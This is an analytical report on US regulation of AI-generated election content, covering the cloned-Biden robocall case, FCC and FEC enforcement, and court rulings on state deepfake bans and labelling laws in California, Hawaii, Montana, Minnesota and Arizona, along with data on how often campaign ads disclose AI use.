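The FEC then had about seven months to apply its guidance before it lost its quorum. It needs four commissioners to approve enforcement and has had too few since 1 May 2025, according to its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026) reported on 7 December that more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting and that roughly a third were nearing the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, who would join Lindenbaum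 and Broussard. All four would have to agree before the FEC could take enforcement action.

The FEC appears not to have applied the guidance to AI material in any public case. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes under the Act when the FEC lacks a quorum. But no agency could bring a civil case under the impersonation ban at any point in the 2026 general election campaign.

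### Phoning voters with a cloned voice

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered the phone to what sounded like President Joe Biden. The voice told them to "save your vote" for November and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and hired a magician to generate the voice for $150. The calls displayed the mobile number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who knew nothing about them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, counted 9,581 calls in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024).

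The Telephone Consumer Protection Act forbids calls to a home line that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's prior consent, with some exceptions. Kramer's message was a recording, so it would have raised the same problem if an impressionist or Biden himself had recorded it. On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial", according to Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024). The ruling matters most for calls that play no recording, where software generates its side of the conversation live.

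Unlike Section 5, this consumer statute reaches political messages, because it regulates how a caller contacts people. It applies even if the caller is selling nothing and the message is true. An official needs to know only how the caller produced the voice and whether the recipient had agreed to the call.

The rule does not cover a volunteer who reads Kramer's script aloud to voters, because the volunteer's voice is not artificial. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC rules voice cloned robocalls are covered by the TCPA* (2024) adds that the ruling does not ban AI or require consent for text that AI has written. The vendor's chatbot that texts voters would therefore fall outside the ruling, though separate limits on automatic dialling might apply.

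The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under another law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids knowingly sending misleading caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The agency verified a sample of 3,000 calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious.

The FCC wrote that a violation of this law does not depend on what the caller says. Yet it relied on the message to show that Kramer intended to defraud voters, citing the fake presidential voice and the suggestion that voting in January would use up a vote in November. The truth of a political message can therefore still matter when an agency has to prove intent. The FCC also had evidence that didn't depend on the message, since Kramer had deliberately used someone else's number and its owner spent the evening receiving calls from confused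 voters.

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025, according to Connecticut Public's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer admitted making the calls and testified that he meant them as a warning about AI.

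He also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll, held in defiance of the national party. According to Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, the defence added that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. The jury's reasons are unknown, but both arguments exploited the precise wording of the state's election laws, and neither would have helped much against a rule about consent.

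Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a non-profit that encourages voting, also sued Kramer. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found him liable under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the Voting Rights Act and two state laws on political calls. His acquittal did not prevent this, because the civil claims rested on different statutes and needed less proof. The report recommended damages of $7,500 for each voter, which the district judge accepted.

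A lawyer for the League called the outcome a "critical precedent", but Kramer never answered the complaint, so the court took the League's allegations as true. He has said he will pay neither the $22,500 nor the FCC's $6 million, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

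### Raising money under a false name

The fundraising ban in the Federal Election Campaign Act is wider than the impersonation ban because it covers "any person", including outside groups and swindlers. Cooksey describes a case against the founder of the "Republican Victory Committee", who raised nearly $50,000 while presenting the committee as an official arm of the Republican Party. A federal court in Texas ruled for the FEC in 2010. An operator who cloned a senator's voice to ask for donations to an unrelated committee would be in a similar legal position.

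The ban covers only lies about who is asking for money. In a 2021 statement that Cooksey cites, two commissioners wrote that misleading donors about how a group will use their money does not violate it. Ordinary fraud law covers some of those cases, as it did when Illinois sued Telemarketing Associates over its appeals for veterans.

Neither law fits the candidate video well, even if the video ends by asking for money. A donor who gives $50 because of the video has believed a lie about the rival, but knows which campaign is asking and what it will do with the money.

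### Suing over a reputation or a likeness

If deepfakes resemble defamation, as Cooksey suggests, the victim would sue in state court. A plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them and that it damaged their reputation. Under the *Sullivan* rule, public officials and candidates must also prove what the Supreme Court calls "actual malice", which means knowing or reckless falsehood rather than spite.

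The actual malice requirement defeats many claims over ordinary campaign lies, because the speaker can say that they misread a voting record or trusted a bad source. A committee that generates footage of a speech nobody gave cannot use that excuse, though supporters who share the footage might be able to if they believed it was real.

A defamation claim over the candidate video would more likely fail on damage to reputation. Plenty of respectable politicians favour higher income taxes, and a court could decide that attributing this view to someone does not defame them, even if it loses them votes. Cooke has a better argument, because the video of her showed her announcing that she wanted to profit from corruption. Van Orden could answer that viewers would take it as satire, and a joke is not a statement of fact if no reasonable viewer would believe it.

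Several candidates threatened legal action over AI advertisements before the midterms. Walker reports that Jessica Bichler, a Democrat running for the North Carolina senate, sent a cease-and-desist letter to the Republican incumbent, Michael Lee, in August. North Carolina has no law against AI in campaign advertisements, so she would have to rely on general law such as defamation. In Texas, Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint over Dan Patrick's football advertisement under the state's deepfake law. The Madison Focal's *Wisconsin ethics panel receives complaint over AI image* (2026) reports that a Wisconsin resident accused Van Orden of breaking the state's AI-disclosure law.

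The recipient of a cease-and-desist letter can ignore it, as Van Orden did when he posted his duck. A defamation suit usually takes far longer than the rest of a campaign, so a candidate who wins one will probably collect damages long after the election. Judges are also very reluctant to order anyone to take down political speech before a trial, because such an order is a prior restraint.

Many states also give people rights over their name, face or voice, but these laws mostly cover use in advertising or trade. The cardiologist in the pill video could probably sue under such a law, but a claim by the rival in the candidate video would often fail for the same reason as under the Lanham Act. The NO FAKES Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in 2024, would give everyone a right over their likeness and voice and penalize unauthorized AI imitations. Its House sponsors did not expect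 it to pass that year, and as of October 2026 Congress still had not set a federal standard for campaign deepfakes.

### Lying about when, where or how to vote

False voting information is the easiest political lie to check because election offices publish the correct date and place, and neither party's policies depend on the answer. Courts may also be more willing to uphold laws against it. Powers Gardner and Cleland note that a federal court struck down California's broad ban on deceptive election media but suggested that a narrow rule about the mechanics of voting could be constitutional.

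Federal prosecutors have often relied on a law from the 1870s against conspiracies to stop people from exercising their constitutional rights. They used it against Douglass Mackey, who in 2016 posted images in which he falsely claimed that Hillary Clinton's supporters could vote by text message. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he conspired with anyone. AI could make the conspiracy requirement more important, since one person can now produce images, voices and messages that once took a group.

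The Voting Rights Act forbids anyone to intimidate, threaten or coerce people for voting, or attempt to do so, and it does not require a conspiracy. In Kramer's case the court treated the call as an attempt to coerce, because it implied that people who voted in the primary would lose their say in November. An attempt was enough, even though all three voters who sued had realized the call was fake and voted anyway.

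That law is harder to apply to a message that only gives the wrong date, because the message tricks voters without threatening them. Courts also disagree about whether private citizens can sue under this part of the Act. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire assumed they could but did not decide the question.

Neither law helps much when a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline by mistake, because a mistake involves no conspiracy or coercion. A Section 5 claim about the chatbot's advertised accuracy looks more promising.

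Some election lies also escape both these laws and defamation law. According to Los Angeles County's registrar, people used AI during California's June 2026 primary to manipulate public footage of ballot counting and support claims of fraud. Such a video contains no false information about how to vote, and it may not identify anyone who could sue for defamation.

### The case for narrow rules

The laws that work best against AI material can be enforced without a general judgement about political truth. Defamation law requires an identifiable victim, rules about voting dates depend on a fact that an official can look up, and the robocall law covers a channel that the government already regulates. These limits leave enforcers less room to favour a party than Ohio's commissioners had when they considered whether the Affordable Care Act paid for abortions.

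Powers Gardner and Cleland want legislatures to build on such rules instead of writing laws about AI. They argue that using AI should neither make lawful conduct unlawful nor excuse unlawful conduct. For instance, a ban on robocalls that give the wrong election date would apply whether the caller cloned a voice or hired an actor, and legislatures would not need to rewrite it when the technology changed. They would also require proof that the speaker knew the statement was false and intended to deceive voters, limit the rules to the period just before an election, and aim them mainly at campaigns and paid consultants.

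One objection is that narrow laws act too late. The FCC fined Kramer eight months after the primary, and the judgment in the voters' lawsuit took about twenty-two months. The objection is weaker where the law can reach a company that carries the message. On 6 February 2024, sixteen days after the calls, the FCC told Lingo to stop originating illegal robocalls. It also told other phone companies that they could block Lingo's traffic if it did not fix the problem within 48 hours. This was too late for New Hampshire's primary but came before most other states had held theirs. Threatening to cut off a phone company is also likely to achieve more than fining a consultant who refuses to pay.

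The objection that narrow laws miss most deception is harder to answer. A campaign that put its own name on the candidate video, posted it online and phoned no one would probably violate none of these laws. Lindenbaum and Broussard acknowledged that regulators were also unlikely to stop foreign adversaries or a "rogue actor". Adding narrow rules of the kind Powers Gardner and Cleland favour would help with fake endorsements and false polling places, but a fabricated opinion about income tax would still be allowed unless a rule against impersonating candidates covered it. By the 2026 midterms, 31 states had decided to regulate election deepfakes directly.

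## State bans and labelling laws for AI election content, and how courts have judged them

Most of those 31 states let a campaign publish a deepfake of its opponent if a label discloses that the content is fake. A smaller group, including Minnesota and Texas, bans such deepfakes outright for some period before an election. The two kinds of law overlap, because a labelling law bans unlabelled deepfakes and a ban may not cover a clearly labelled parody.

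States cannot enforce all of the laws they have passed on AI election content. Federal trial judges ruled against California's law in August 2025, Hawaii's in January 2026 and Montana's in September 2026. Minnesota's law has survived so far only because judges there have not decided whether it is constitutional.

### What a typical law contains

Hawaii's Act 191, passed in 2024, regulates "materially deceptive media", a phrase that many states use and define differently. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a definition with four parts:

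- the content is an advertisement, which means that it identifies a candidate or ballot question and takes a side;
- it depicts someone saying or doing something they did not say or do;
- it would make a reasonable viewer or listener believe that they did;
- someone made it with AI or other digital technology.

The candidate video meets all four. The reasonable viewer resembles the reasonable consumer in the FTC's test, but Hawaii's definition depends on whether the footage is genuine rather than, as under Section 5, whether the message misleads. If the rival did favour higher taxes but had never said so on camera, the fake video would still fit the definition. A typed leaflet that falsely accused the rival of favouring higher taxes probably would not.

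Legislatures then add limits, which vary much more. In *Don't California My Arizona*, Wilson and Woynerowski, two lawyers at the firm Holtzman Vogel, describe Arizona's version and urge other states to copy it. The table compares it with three others.

| | California (AB 2839) | Hawaii (Act 191) | Minnesota | Arizona (SB 1359) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or intent | Likely to harm a candidate, or to undermine confidence in a result | Reckless about the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Deepfake must be "deceptive and fraudulent" |
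| Period | From 120 days before an election, and for some content until 60 days after | February of an election year until the general election | 90 days before an election or party convention, and during absentee voting | 90 days before an election |
| Effect of a label | Permits satire and candidates' fakes of themselves | Permits the content | Can take parody outside the law | Permits the content |
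| Main penalty | Damages and court orders | Criminal charges, fines, damages and court orders | Criminal charges and loss of office | $10 a day, later $25 |

The state of mind a law requires matters most for people who share a fake they did not make. As passed in 2023, Minnesota's law covered anyone who knew or "reasonably should know" that an item was a deepfake (quoted in Colloton 2026, *Kohls v. Ellison*). That is easier to prove than the knowing or reckless falsehood that *Sullivan* requires for defamation. A supporter who carelessly believed the candidate video and posted it to help defeat the rival could have been guilty.

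Most of these laws exempt the news media and technology companies to some degree. Hawaii exempted broadcasters that had no part in creating the content, and online services unless they knew that it was deceptive and intended to deceive residents. Hawaii did not exempt satire, and California did so only if it was labelled as manipulated "for purposes of satire or parody".

Many people and groups could sue under these laws. In Hawaii, they included the person depicted, any candidate likely to be injured, and any organisation representing voters likely to be deceived. California let any recipient of the content sue, even over a repost. Ohio had let anyone file a complaint, but complainants there could not collect damages.

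### California and Hawaii

The California case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts videos under the name Mr Reagan, published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI-generated copy of Kamala Harris's voice said things she had never said. He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without the label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, complained that the video was misleading and signed AB 2839 that September. Kohls sued, and The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, later joined him.

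Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied at a minimum, because the law was content-based and covered political expression. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, and he cited the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire as an example of the danger.

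California argued that AB 2839 fit the long-standing First Amendment exceptions for defamation and fraud. Judge Mendez answered that a defamation plaintiff must have suffered harm, whereas AB 2839 punished content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause it. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and was injured, and AB 2839 required neither. He objected most to how many people could sue, which he thought would invite malicious lawsuits.

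The law then failed strict scrutiny because California had not shown that less restrictive measures would be ineffective. Mendez listed defamation, copyright and privacy law, fact-checking, public education and counter-speech as alternatives. California's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast to correct. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to the chatbot Grok and to Community Notes, corrections that X users write and rate.

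Some of those alternatives are weaker than Mendez suggested. Defamation law would probably not cover the candidate video, and Grok is an odd choice given how other chatbots performed on election questions in 2026. But the state had the burden of proving that the alternatives fail, and these doubts are not enough to meet it.

Mendez also found the law too vague, because nobody can reliably predict what will harm a candidate. He imagined a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might please the candidate's supporters and put off everyone else. When he asked California's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video that prompted the case, the lawyer took no position.

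Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, welcomed the ruling as a sign that private remedies such as crowd-sourced fact-checking should come before government ones. Mendez barred the state from enforcing AB 2839 only against the people who had sued, although Wilson and Woynerowski write as if he had blocked it for everyone. His reasoning would help anyone else the state pursued, but it does not bind other judges.

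Hawaii lost more completely when the Babylon Bee sued there too, along with Dawn O'Brien, a resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers. O'Brien wanted to post AI-generated images of Governor Josh Green holding signs with slogans such as "Free speech is cancelled", and of Donald Trump endorsing him. She said she would hold back because she was unwilling to add a label or risk prosecution.

Judge Shanlyn Park ruled that Act 191 was content-based, discriminated between speakers and failed strict scrutiny. It discriminated between speakers because it exempted broadcasters and online services. The law also covered any change made with "digital technology", a term it did not define, and the state's lawyer conceded that it could apply to a private message seen by one person.

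The opinion is weakest in its handling of the evidence. Park was deciding the case without a trial, and wrote that a judge at that stage does not weigh evidence. But she concluded that counter-speech "appears to be a viable" alternative, even though the experts disagreed about whether it works against deepfakes. Her reasoning about teaching voters to recognise fakes was stronger, because the state's own expert agreed that this helps and objected mainly that it would take more resources than a ban. The Supreme Court has held that a state may not restrict speech merely because doing so is more efficient.

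Park barred the defendant officials from enforcing Act 191 against anyone. According to *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at ADF, Hawaii settled in May 2026 and paid more than $118,000 in legal fees.

The two rulings are not fully independent. The Babylon Bee was a plaintiff in both cases, the states' experts made much the same points, and Park quoted Mendez at length. Two judges found the same arguments persuasive, but an appeals court could still disagree.

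### Montana's altered flyers

Montana's Senate Bill 25 looked more modest. Its main sponsor, Democratic state senator Janet Ellis, said it "doesn't prohibit" a deepfake and only requires a disclosure, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*.

The case that tested Montana's law involved paper mail. Accountability in State Government, a political committee whose treasurer is the former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, altered real photographs of candidates to add pride flags and preferred pronouns, then sent them out on flyers. Drew reported in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* that two of the targets were lawmakers running in Republican primaries. Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who wrote to the committee that he was investigating and gave it a deadline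 to respond. The committee and Bartel sued on 6 May 2026.

Their lawyers argued that the flyers were not fakes. A reader might well take a pride flag drawn onto a photograph as a comment on the candidate's voting record, much like a cartoon of a politician in a king's crown. Other readers would believe that the candidate had really waved the flag. Altered photographs are therefore a harder case than the candidate video, which works only if viewers believe it.

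The commissioner said he would dismiss the complaints, but Judge Susan Watters decided that this did not end the case. On 16 September she issued a preliminary injunction, an order that protects plaintiffs during a case if they are likely to win it. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she reasoned that the law was content-based and viewpoint-based and that, although it served a compelling interest, it was not narrowly tailored to that interest.

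Watters limited the order to the plaintiffs, citing *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted judges' power to block a policy for everyone. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reported that the order cleared the way for the committee's advertising in that autumn's legislative races. For the last seven weeks of the campaign, the law still applied to any rival committee that had not sued.

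Her ruling on Montana's law may matter more to other states than Mendez's ruling on California's. California's law banned most of the content it covered, so the state's lawyers could believe that a labelling law would have done better in court. Montana's law failed the same test even though its sponsor described it as a labelling law.

### Whether a harm requirement takes sides

Legislators usually add a requirement of harm to a candidate to narrow the law. Justice Breyer encouraged this in his *Alvarez* opinion because he thought a law against lies had a better chance of being upheld if it required proof of specific harm. The requirement also excludes trivial fakes, such as a video altered to give a candidate a different tie.

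Judge Mendez found AB 2839 defective because it punished deepfakes that could harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in an election, but not those that helped a candidate or promoted confidence. He called this the "essence of viewpoint discrimination". A campaign could fake footage of its own candidate rescuing a child from a flood and face at most a labelling rule, but its opponent could not fake footage of the same candidate walking past the child. Washington's old law against false campaign statements was similarly one-sided.

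A state can sometimes save a broad law by pointing to its many valid uses, but Mendez held that this defence is unavailable when the law favours some viewpoints over others, because the bias is present every time officials apply it.

The wording may still not have been biased. AB 2839 referred to harm to "a candidate", who need not be the person in the video. In a two-person race, a fake that makes one candidate look heroic harms the other's prospects, so a judge could have read the law to cover flattering fakes as well. Mendez's ruling on vagueness is also in tension with his ruling on viewpoint. If nobody can tell whether the open-borders video would help or harm a candidate, it is hard to be sure which message the law disfavours. The Montana flyers illustrate the problem, since a pride flag that loses votes in a Republican primary might win them in a Democratic one.

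Defamation law also covers damaging falsehoods but not flattering ones, and few people think that this makes it unconstitutional. Mendez suggested that California could limit lawsuits to candidates "actually harmed by unprotected false speech", so he cannot have thought that every harm requirement is unconstitutional. A harm requirement becomes a problem when a legislature applies it to speech that the First Amendment protects.

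Hawaii's wording mostly avoided this problem. Act 191 covered content that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted, in either direction, and Park agreed that it did not take sides on its face. She added in a footnote that it probably would take sides in practice, because nobody sues over a fake that helps them. But that reasoning overlooks the opponent, since Hawaii let any candidate who was likely to be injured sue. Green's rival could therefore have sued over a fake that improved Green's chances.

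Hawaii's law failed despite its neutral wording because it was still content-based and Park thought the risk of "changing the voting behavior of voters" was too vague to guide anyone. A legislature can avoid viewpoint discrimination by restricting fakes that would mislead voters about what a candidate said or did, regardless of who benefits. The law would still have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which neither California's nor Hawaii's did.

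### Why Minnesota's law is still in force

Kohls also sued in Minnesota, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. Minnesota's law is harsher than the ones courts struck down. It is a criminal ban, and a state or local candidate who breaks it forfeits the nomination or the office.

In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, which had struck down Minnesota's older law against false campaign statements, left the state's ban on election deepfakes in place without deciding whether it is constitutional. Judge Colloton's opinion held that Kohls could not sue because the labels on his parody videos told viewers the speech was not real, so the videos were not deepfakes under the statute. Franson could sue because she had shared the video without a label, and a governor and a senator had apparently found it realistic. But Franson,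 who had voted for the ban as a legislator, waited sixteen months after it passed before seeking an urgent order, and the court did not grant her one.

The Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (*Kohls v. Ellison*, web page, 2024, since updated). The case is now on hold in the trial court for possible coordination with a suit by X Corp., which owns X.

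In 2025 the trial judge paused X Corp.'s constitutional claims against Minnesota's ban until the Kohls appeal was over, but let the company argue that the ban is overridden by Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for users' posts (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). That December the judge ruled that X Corp. lacked standing to make the argument because it had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes "with the specific intent to injure a candidate" (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). X Corp. amended its complaint, and the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has asked the judge to dismiss that version too, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

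Minnesota has defended its law largely by arguing that it does not apply to the people who challenge it. This strategy has worked, but each success slightly narrows what the law covers. The law no longer covers labelled parody, and it may not cover a platform that is indifferent to its users' motives.

If a judge reaches the merits, the state will need better evidence than it first offered. It filed two expert declarations to show that counter-speech cannot deal with deepfakes. One, by the misinformation researcher Jeff Hancock, cited a nonexistent article generated by ChatGPT, which Hancock had used, and the judge excluded the declaration.

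### Why "paid for by" is acceptable and an AI label may not be

Judges object to compulsory AI labels on political advertising, even though Americans are used to other compulsory labels there. Every federal candidate's television advertisement, for example, must state who paid for it. The Supreme Court has approved two kinds of compulsory disclosure that are relevant to AI labels, but neither quite covers them.

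The leading case on required disclosures in commercial speech is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that the state could require him to mention those costs. A government may require a seller to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. A law requiring the pill company to disclose that its cardiologist is computer-generated would very likely meet this low standard.

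The candidate video isn't selling anything, so *Zauderer* does not apply. The model for campaign advertising is *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which is famous for freeing corporate election spending. Eight of the nine justices also upheld a rule requiring the non-profit Citizens United to state in its advertisements that it was responsible for them. They asked whether the rule had a substantial relation to a sufficiently important government interest, and found that voters benefit from knowing who is speaking. The Court called this test exacting scrutiny, but it is easier to satisfy than the test Kennedy gave the same name in *Alvarez*.

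California asked Mendez to apply this easier test to its satire label. He refused, writing that satirists work in a creative setting that has little in common with campaign finance, and that even a transparency rule triggers strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech.

The first reason is persuasive because a "paid for by" line only identifies the speaker, while an AI label interrupts the message with a warning not to believe it. Satire depends on the audience working that out for themselves, and Mendez wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke." California also required lettering so large that the label would often have filled the screen. Mendez cited an earlier ruling against a San Francisco health warning that would have taken up a fifth of each soft-drink advertisement, so a label as intrusive as California's might fail even on a commercial product.

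The second reason seems too broad. Taken literally, it would invalidate the "paid for by" line, which also compels speech outside commerce and which the Supreme Court has upheld. Mendez cited *Citizens United* only for its remark that the First Amendment rests on mistrust of government power. He based the strict test on *Riley*, the charitable fundraising case, and on later rulings about compelled notices. None of those cases involved a campaign advertisement, so it remains unsettled whether the strict test applies to a label required only for campaigns.

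He also considered keeping the label rule without its size requirement. That would have required labels from satirists and from candidates who faked themselves, but not on fakes meant to deceive. Hawaii's law was structured differently, in that a label would have protected any deepfake, but Park reached the same result. Hawaii's label had to be as large as the largest text on screen and stay up for the whole video. If the creator had altered existing footage, the video also had to cite the original.

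Another California label law, AB 2355, is much more consistent with *Citizens United*. It requires political committees to state that an advertisement was "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". Committees already have to put their names on their advertisements, so one more factual sentence is a small burden. The law does not apply to individuals, so it did not cover the AI videos that supporters of Spencer Pratt made during the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, which showed him as Batman and as a Jedi knight.

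"Paid for by" is true of every advertisement and implies nothing bad about any of them, but many viewers will read "altered using artificial intelligence" as "false", though the campaign may only have used AI to draw a sunset. A judge who accepts that point could decide that the AI label is a comment on the message.

### The drafting that might survive

Mendez suggested that California could narrow the law by allowing suits only from candidates who had suffered real harm, or by covering only falsehoods that actually interfere with voting or intimidate voters, or only falsehoods about checkable facts such as the date and place of an election. None of these versions would cover the candidate video, which is presumably why California wrote a broader law.

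Arizona regulates deepfakes through two laws. SB 1359 requires a clear disclosure on deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election, but exempts satire. HB 2394 lets a person sue over a digital impersonation within two years of its publication. The main remedy is a court declaration that the recording is not genuine, and the court must rule on an emergency request within two business days.

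Wilson and Woynerowski write that this framework "passes constitutional muster", but they are advocates and cite no decision that upholds either law. Their comparison with California is fair, though limited. Arizona's rules apply for a shorter period than California's, give far fewer people the right to sue and do not require satirists to add a label that undermines the joke.

But Arizona's disclosure rule is still content-based, and a judge who followed Mendez or Park would ask why counter-speech was not enough. Wilson and Woynerowski emphasize Arizona's requirement that a deepfake be "fraudulent" as well as deceptive, but they do not say that the state demands proof of reliance or injury, the elements of fraud that California's law lacked. The satire exemption also requires someone to decide what counts as satire. Dan Patrick's campaign called its altered football footage obvious parody,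 and any campaign that an opponent accuses will be tempted to make the same claim.

SB 1359's small penalties may make it easier to defend in court but too weak to work in practice. The penalty is $10 a day for the first fifteen days and $25 a day after that, so a committee that ran the candidate video without a label for the full 90 days would owe $2,025. A company that violates an FTC order can owe more than twenty times that for a single day.

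The declaration is the more promising idea. It doesn't remove content or fine anyone, so it deters much less speech. It also gives the victim counter-speech backed by a judge's authority, which is better than a denial.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered both a ban and a labelling requirement for AI election content. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the ban, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 1213), in March 2025 with Republican support. The bill would prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media about a candidate for federal office in order to influence an election or raise money. It would exempt news coverage and satire, and would allow the candidate depicted to sue for damages or a court order.

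The bill avoids several of California's mistakes. It doesn't require harm to a candidate, so it covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, and it doesn't let recipients sue. But the person depicted would bring most of the cases, and a candidate is unlikely to sue over a fake that makes them look good. Park made this point in her footnote about her own state's law, but it applies better to this bill. The bill would also ban the candidate video even if it carried a label, which gives opponents the obvious argument that a labelling requirement would be less restrictive.

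The labelling bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, would have required a disclaimer on political advertisements that AI had created or substantially altered. The Senate Rules Committee approved it in May 2024 along with an earlier version of S. 1213, but neither became law. S. 1213 will lapse unless Congress passes it before its session ends in early January 2027.

### How the laws do on even-handedness

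Officials have an easier question to answer under these laws than under Ohio's, since whether a candidate ever spoke certain words is a matter of record. But the additional elements still required judgement. To enforce AB 2839, an official had to predict what would lose a candidate votes, which campaign consultants often disagree about.

It also matters who applies these laws. Hawaii's governor appoints the state's attorney general, so O'Brien could have faced prosecution by an appointee of the man she wanted to mock. Washington's justices had raised the same objection to their state's commission. Arizona does better under HB 2394 by leaving the decision to a judge, though someone still has to collect the fines under SB 1359.

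None of the laws named a party. Judges nonetheless considered California's and Montana's laws not neutrally worded, while Hawaii's, Minnesota's and Arizona's seem to be neutral. Even the neutral laws would probably have affected mainly Republicans in 2026, given how much of the AI advertising was theirs.

Almost no evidence exists about how these laws are enforced. The people who challenged the California, Hawaii and Minnesota laws feared prosecution but had not faced it. Montana's commissioner did open investigations, but some of the complainants were Republicans and so was the man they complained about, so the episode is little guide to how the commissioner would treat the two parties. Nobody appears to have published complaints and outcomes by party for any of these laws.

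The legal process is still too slow everywhere except, on paper, in Arizona. Montana's candidates complained in April, before the June primary, but the ruling that protected the flyers came in September. Minnesota's penalty would come even later, because a prosecutor would need a conviction before a winning candidate lost the office, and the penalty would then overturn a choice voters had already made.

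## Whether campaigns label AI content, and what labels do to voters

Twenty-eight of the 31 states with election deepfake laws rely on disclosure, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Even if the courts allow them, such laws help voters only if campaigns label their AI content and the labels change what viewers believe. Campaigns mostly haven't labeled it, and experiments on whether labels change beliefs have had only partly encouraging results.

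### How many AI advertisements carry a label

By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. Rogelberg reports that more than 70 percent of them did not disclose the use of AI. In *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, Greenwood (2026) puts the labelled share at 27 percent and says the advertisements ran in 34 states.

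Labelling had become rarer since the Wesleyan Media Project's September count, in which 31 percent of 164 advertisements had a disclaimer. If the October list adds to the September one, about one in seven of the new advertisements had a label. Unlabelled advertisements also tended to cost more, making up 69 percent of the advertisements in September but 78 percent of the spending.

The true labelled share is probably lower still. Wesleyan's researchers found advertisements by following news reports, watching for AI visuals and searching for AI disclaimers. Searching for disclaimers finds only labelled advertisements, and the other two methods miss unlabelled fakes that look real and get no news coverage.

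These figures do not measure lawbreaking, because some states have no law on the subject and most of the others regulate only deceptive content. To calculate a compliance rate, researchers would have to count only the advertisements that legally needed a label, which means deciding which ones were deceptive.

In some cases the omission looks more serious. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, ran a 43-second advertisement in which AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, stroll through a park and have a conversation that makes them look bad. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) reports that the words "paid for by Blakeman for New York" appeared throughout in small text, so there was evidently room to disclose the use of AI as well. The advertisement never mentioned AI, although New York requires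 such a disclosure in political communications. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August.

### What campaigns posted online

In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) examined websites, emails and X posts from campaigns for offices ranging from mayor to US senator. Their dataset covers 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025, though they could find websites for only 8,171 and X accounts for only 4,246. They did not analyse video, so they would have missed the candidate video.

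The researchers checked the text with Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and the images with GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. The tools flagged 7.6 percent of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1 percent of about 105,000 images.

The image figure is unreliable. The researchers tested their image detector on 340 pictures that an earlier study had sorted, half of them AI-made. It agreed with the earlier labels on 78.3 percent of the pictures. It missed AI in 16.5 percent of all 340 and wrongly flagged 5.2 percent, which means it missed about a third of the AI-made pictures and flagged about a tenth of the genuine ones. At that rate, it would have flagged more than 6.1 percent of the campaigns' images even if no campaign had used AI.

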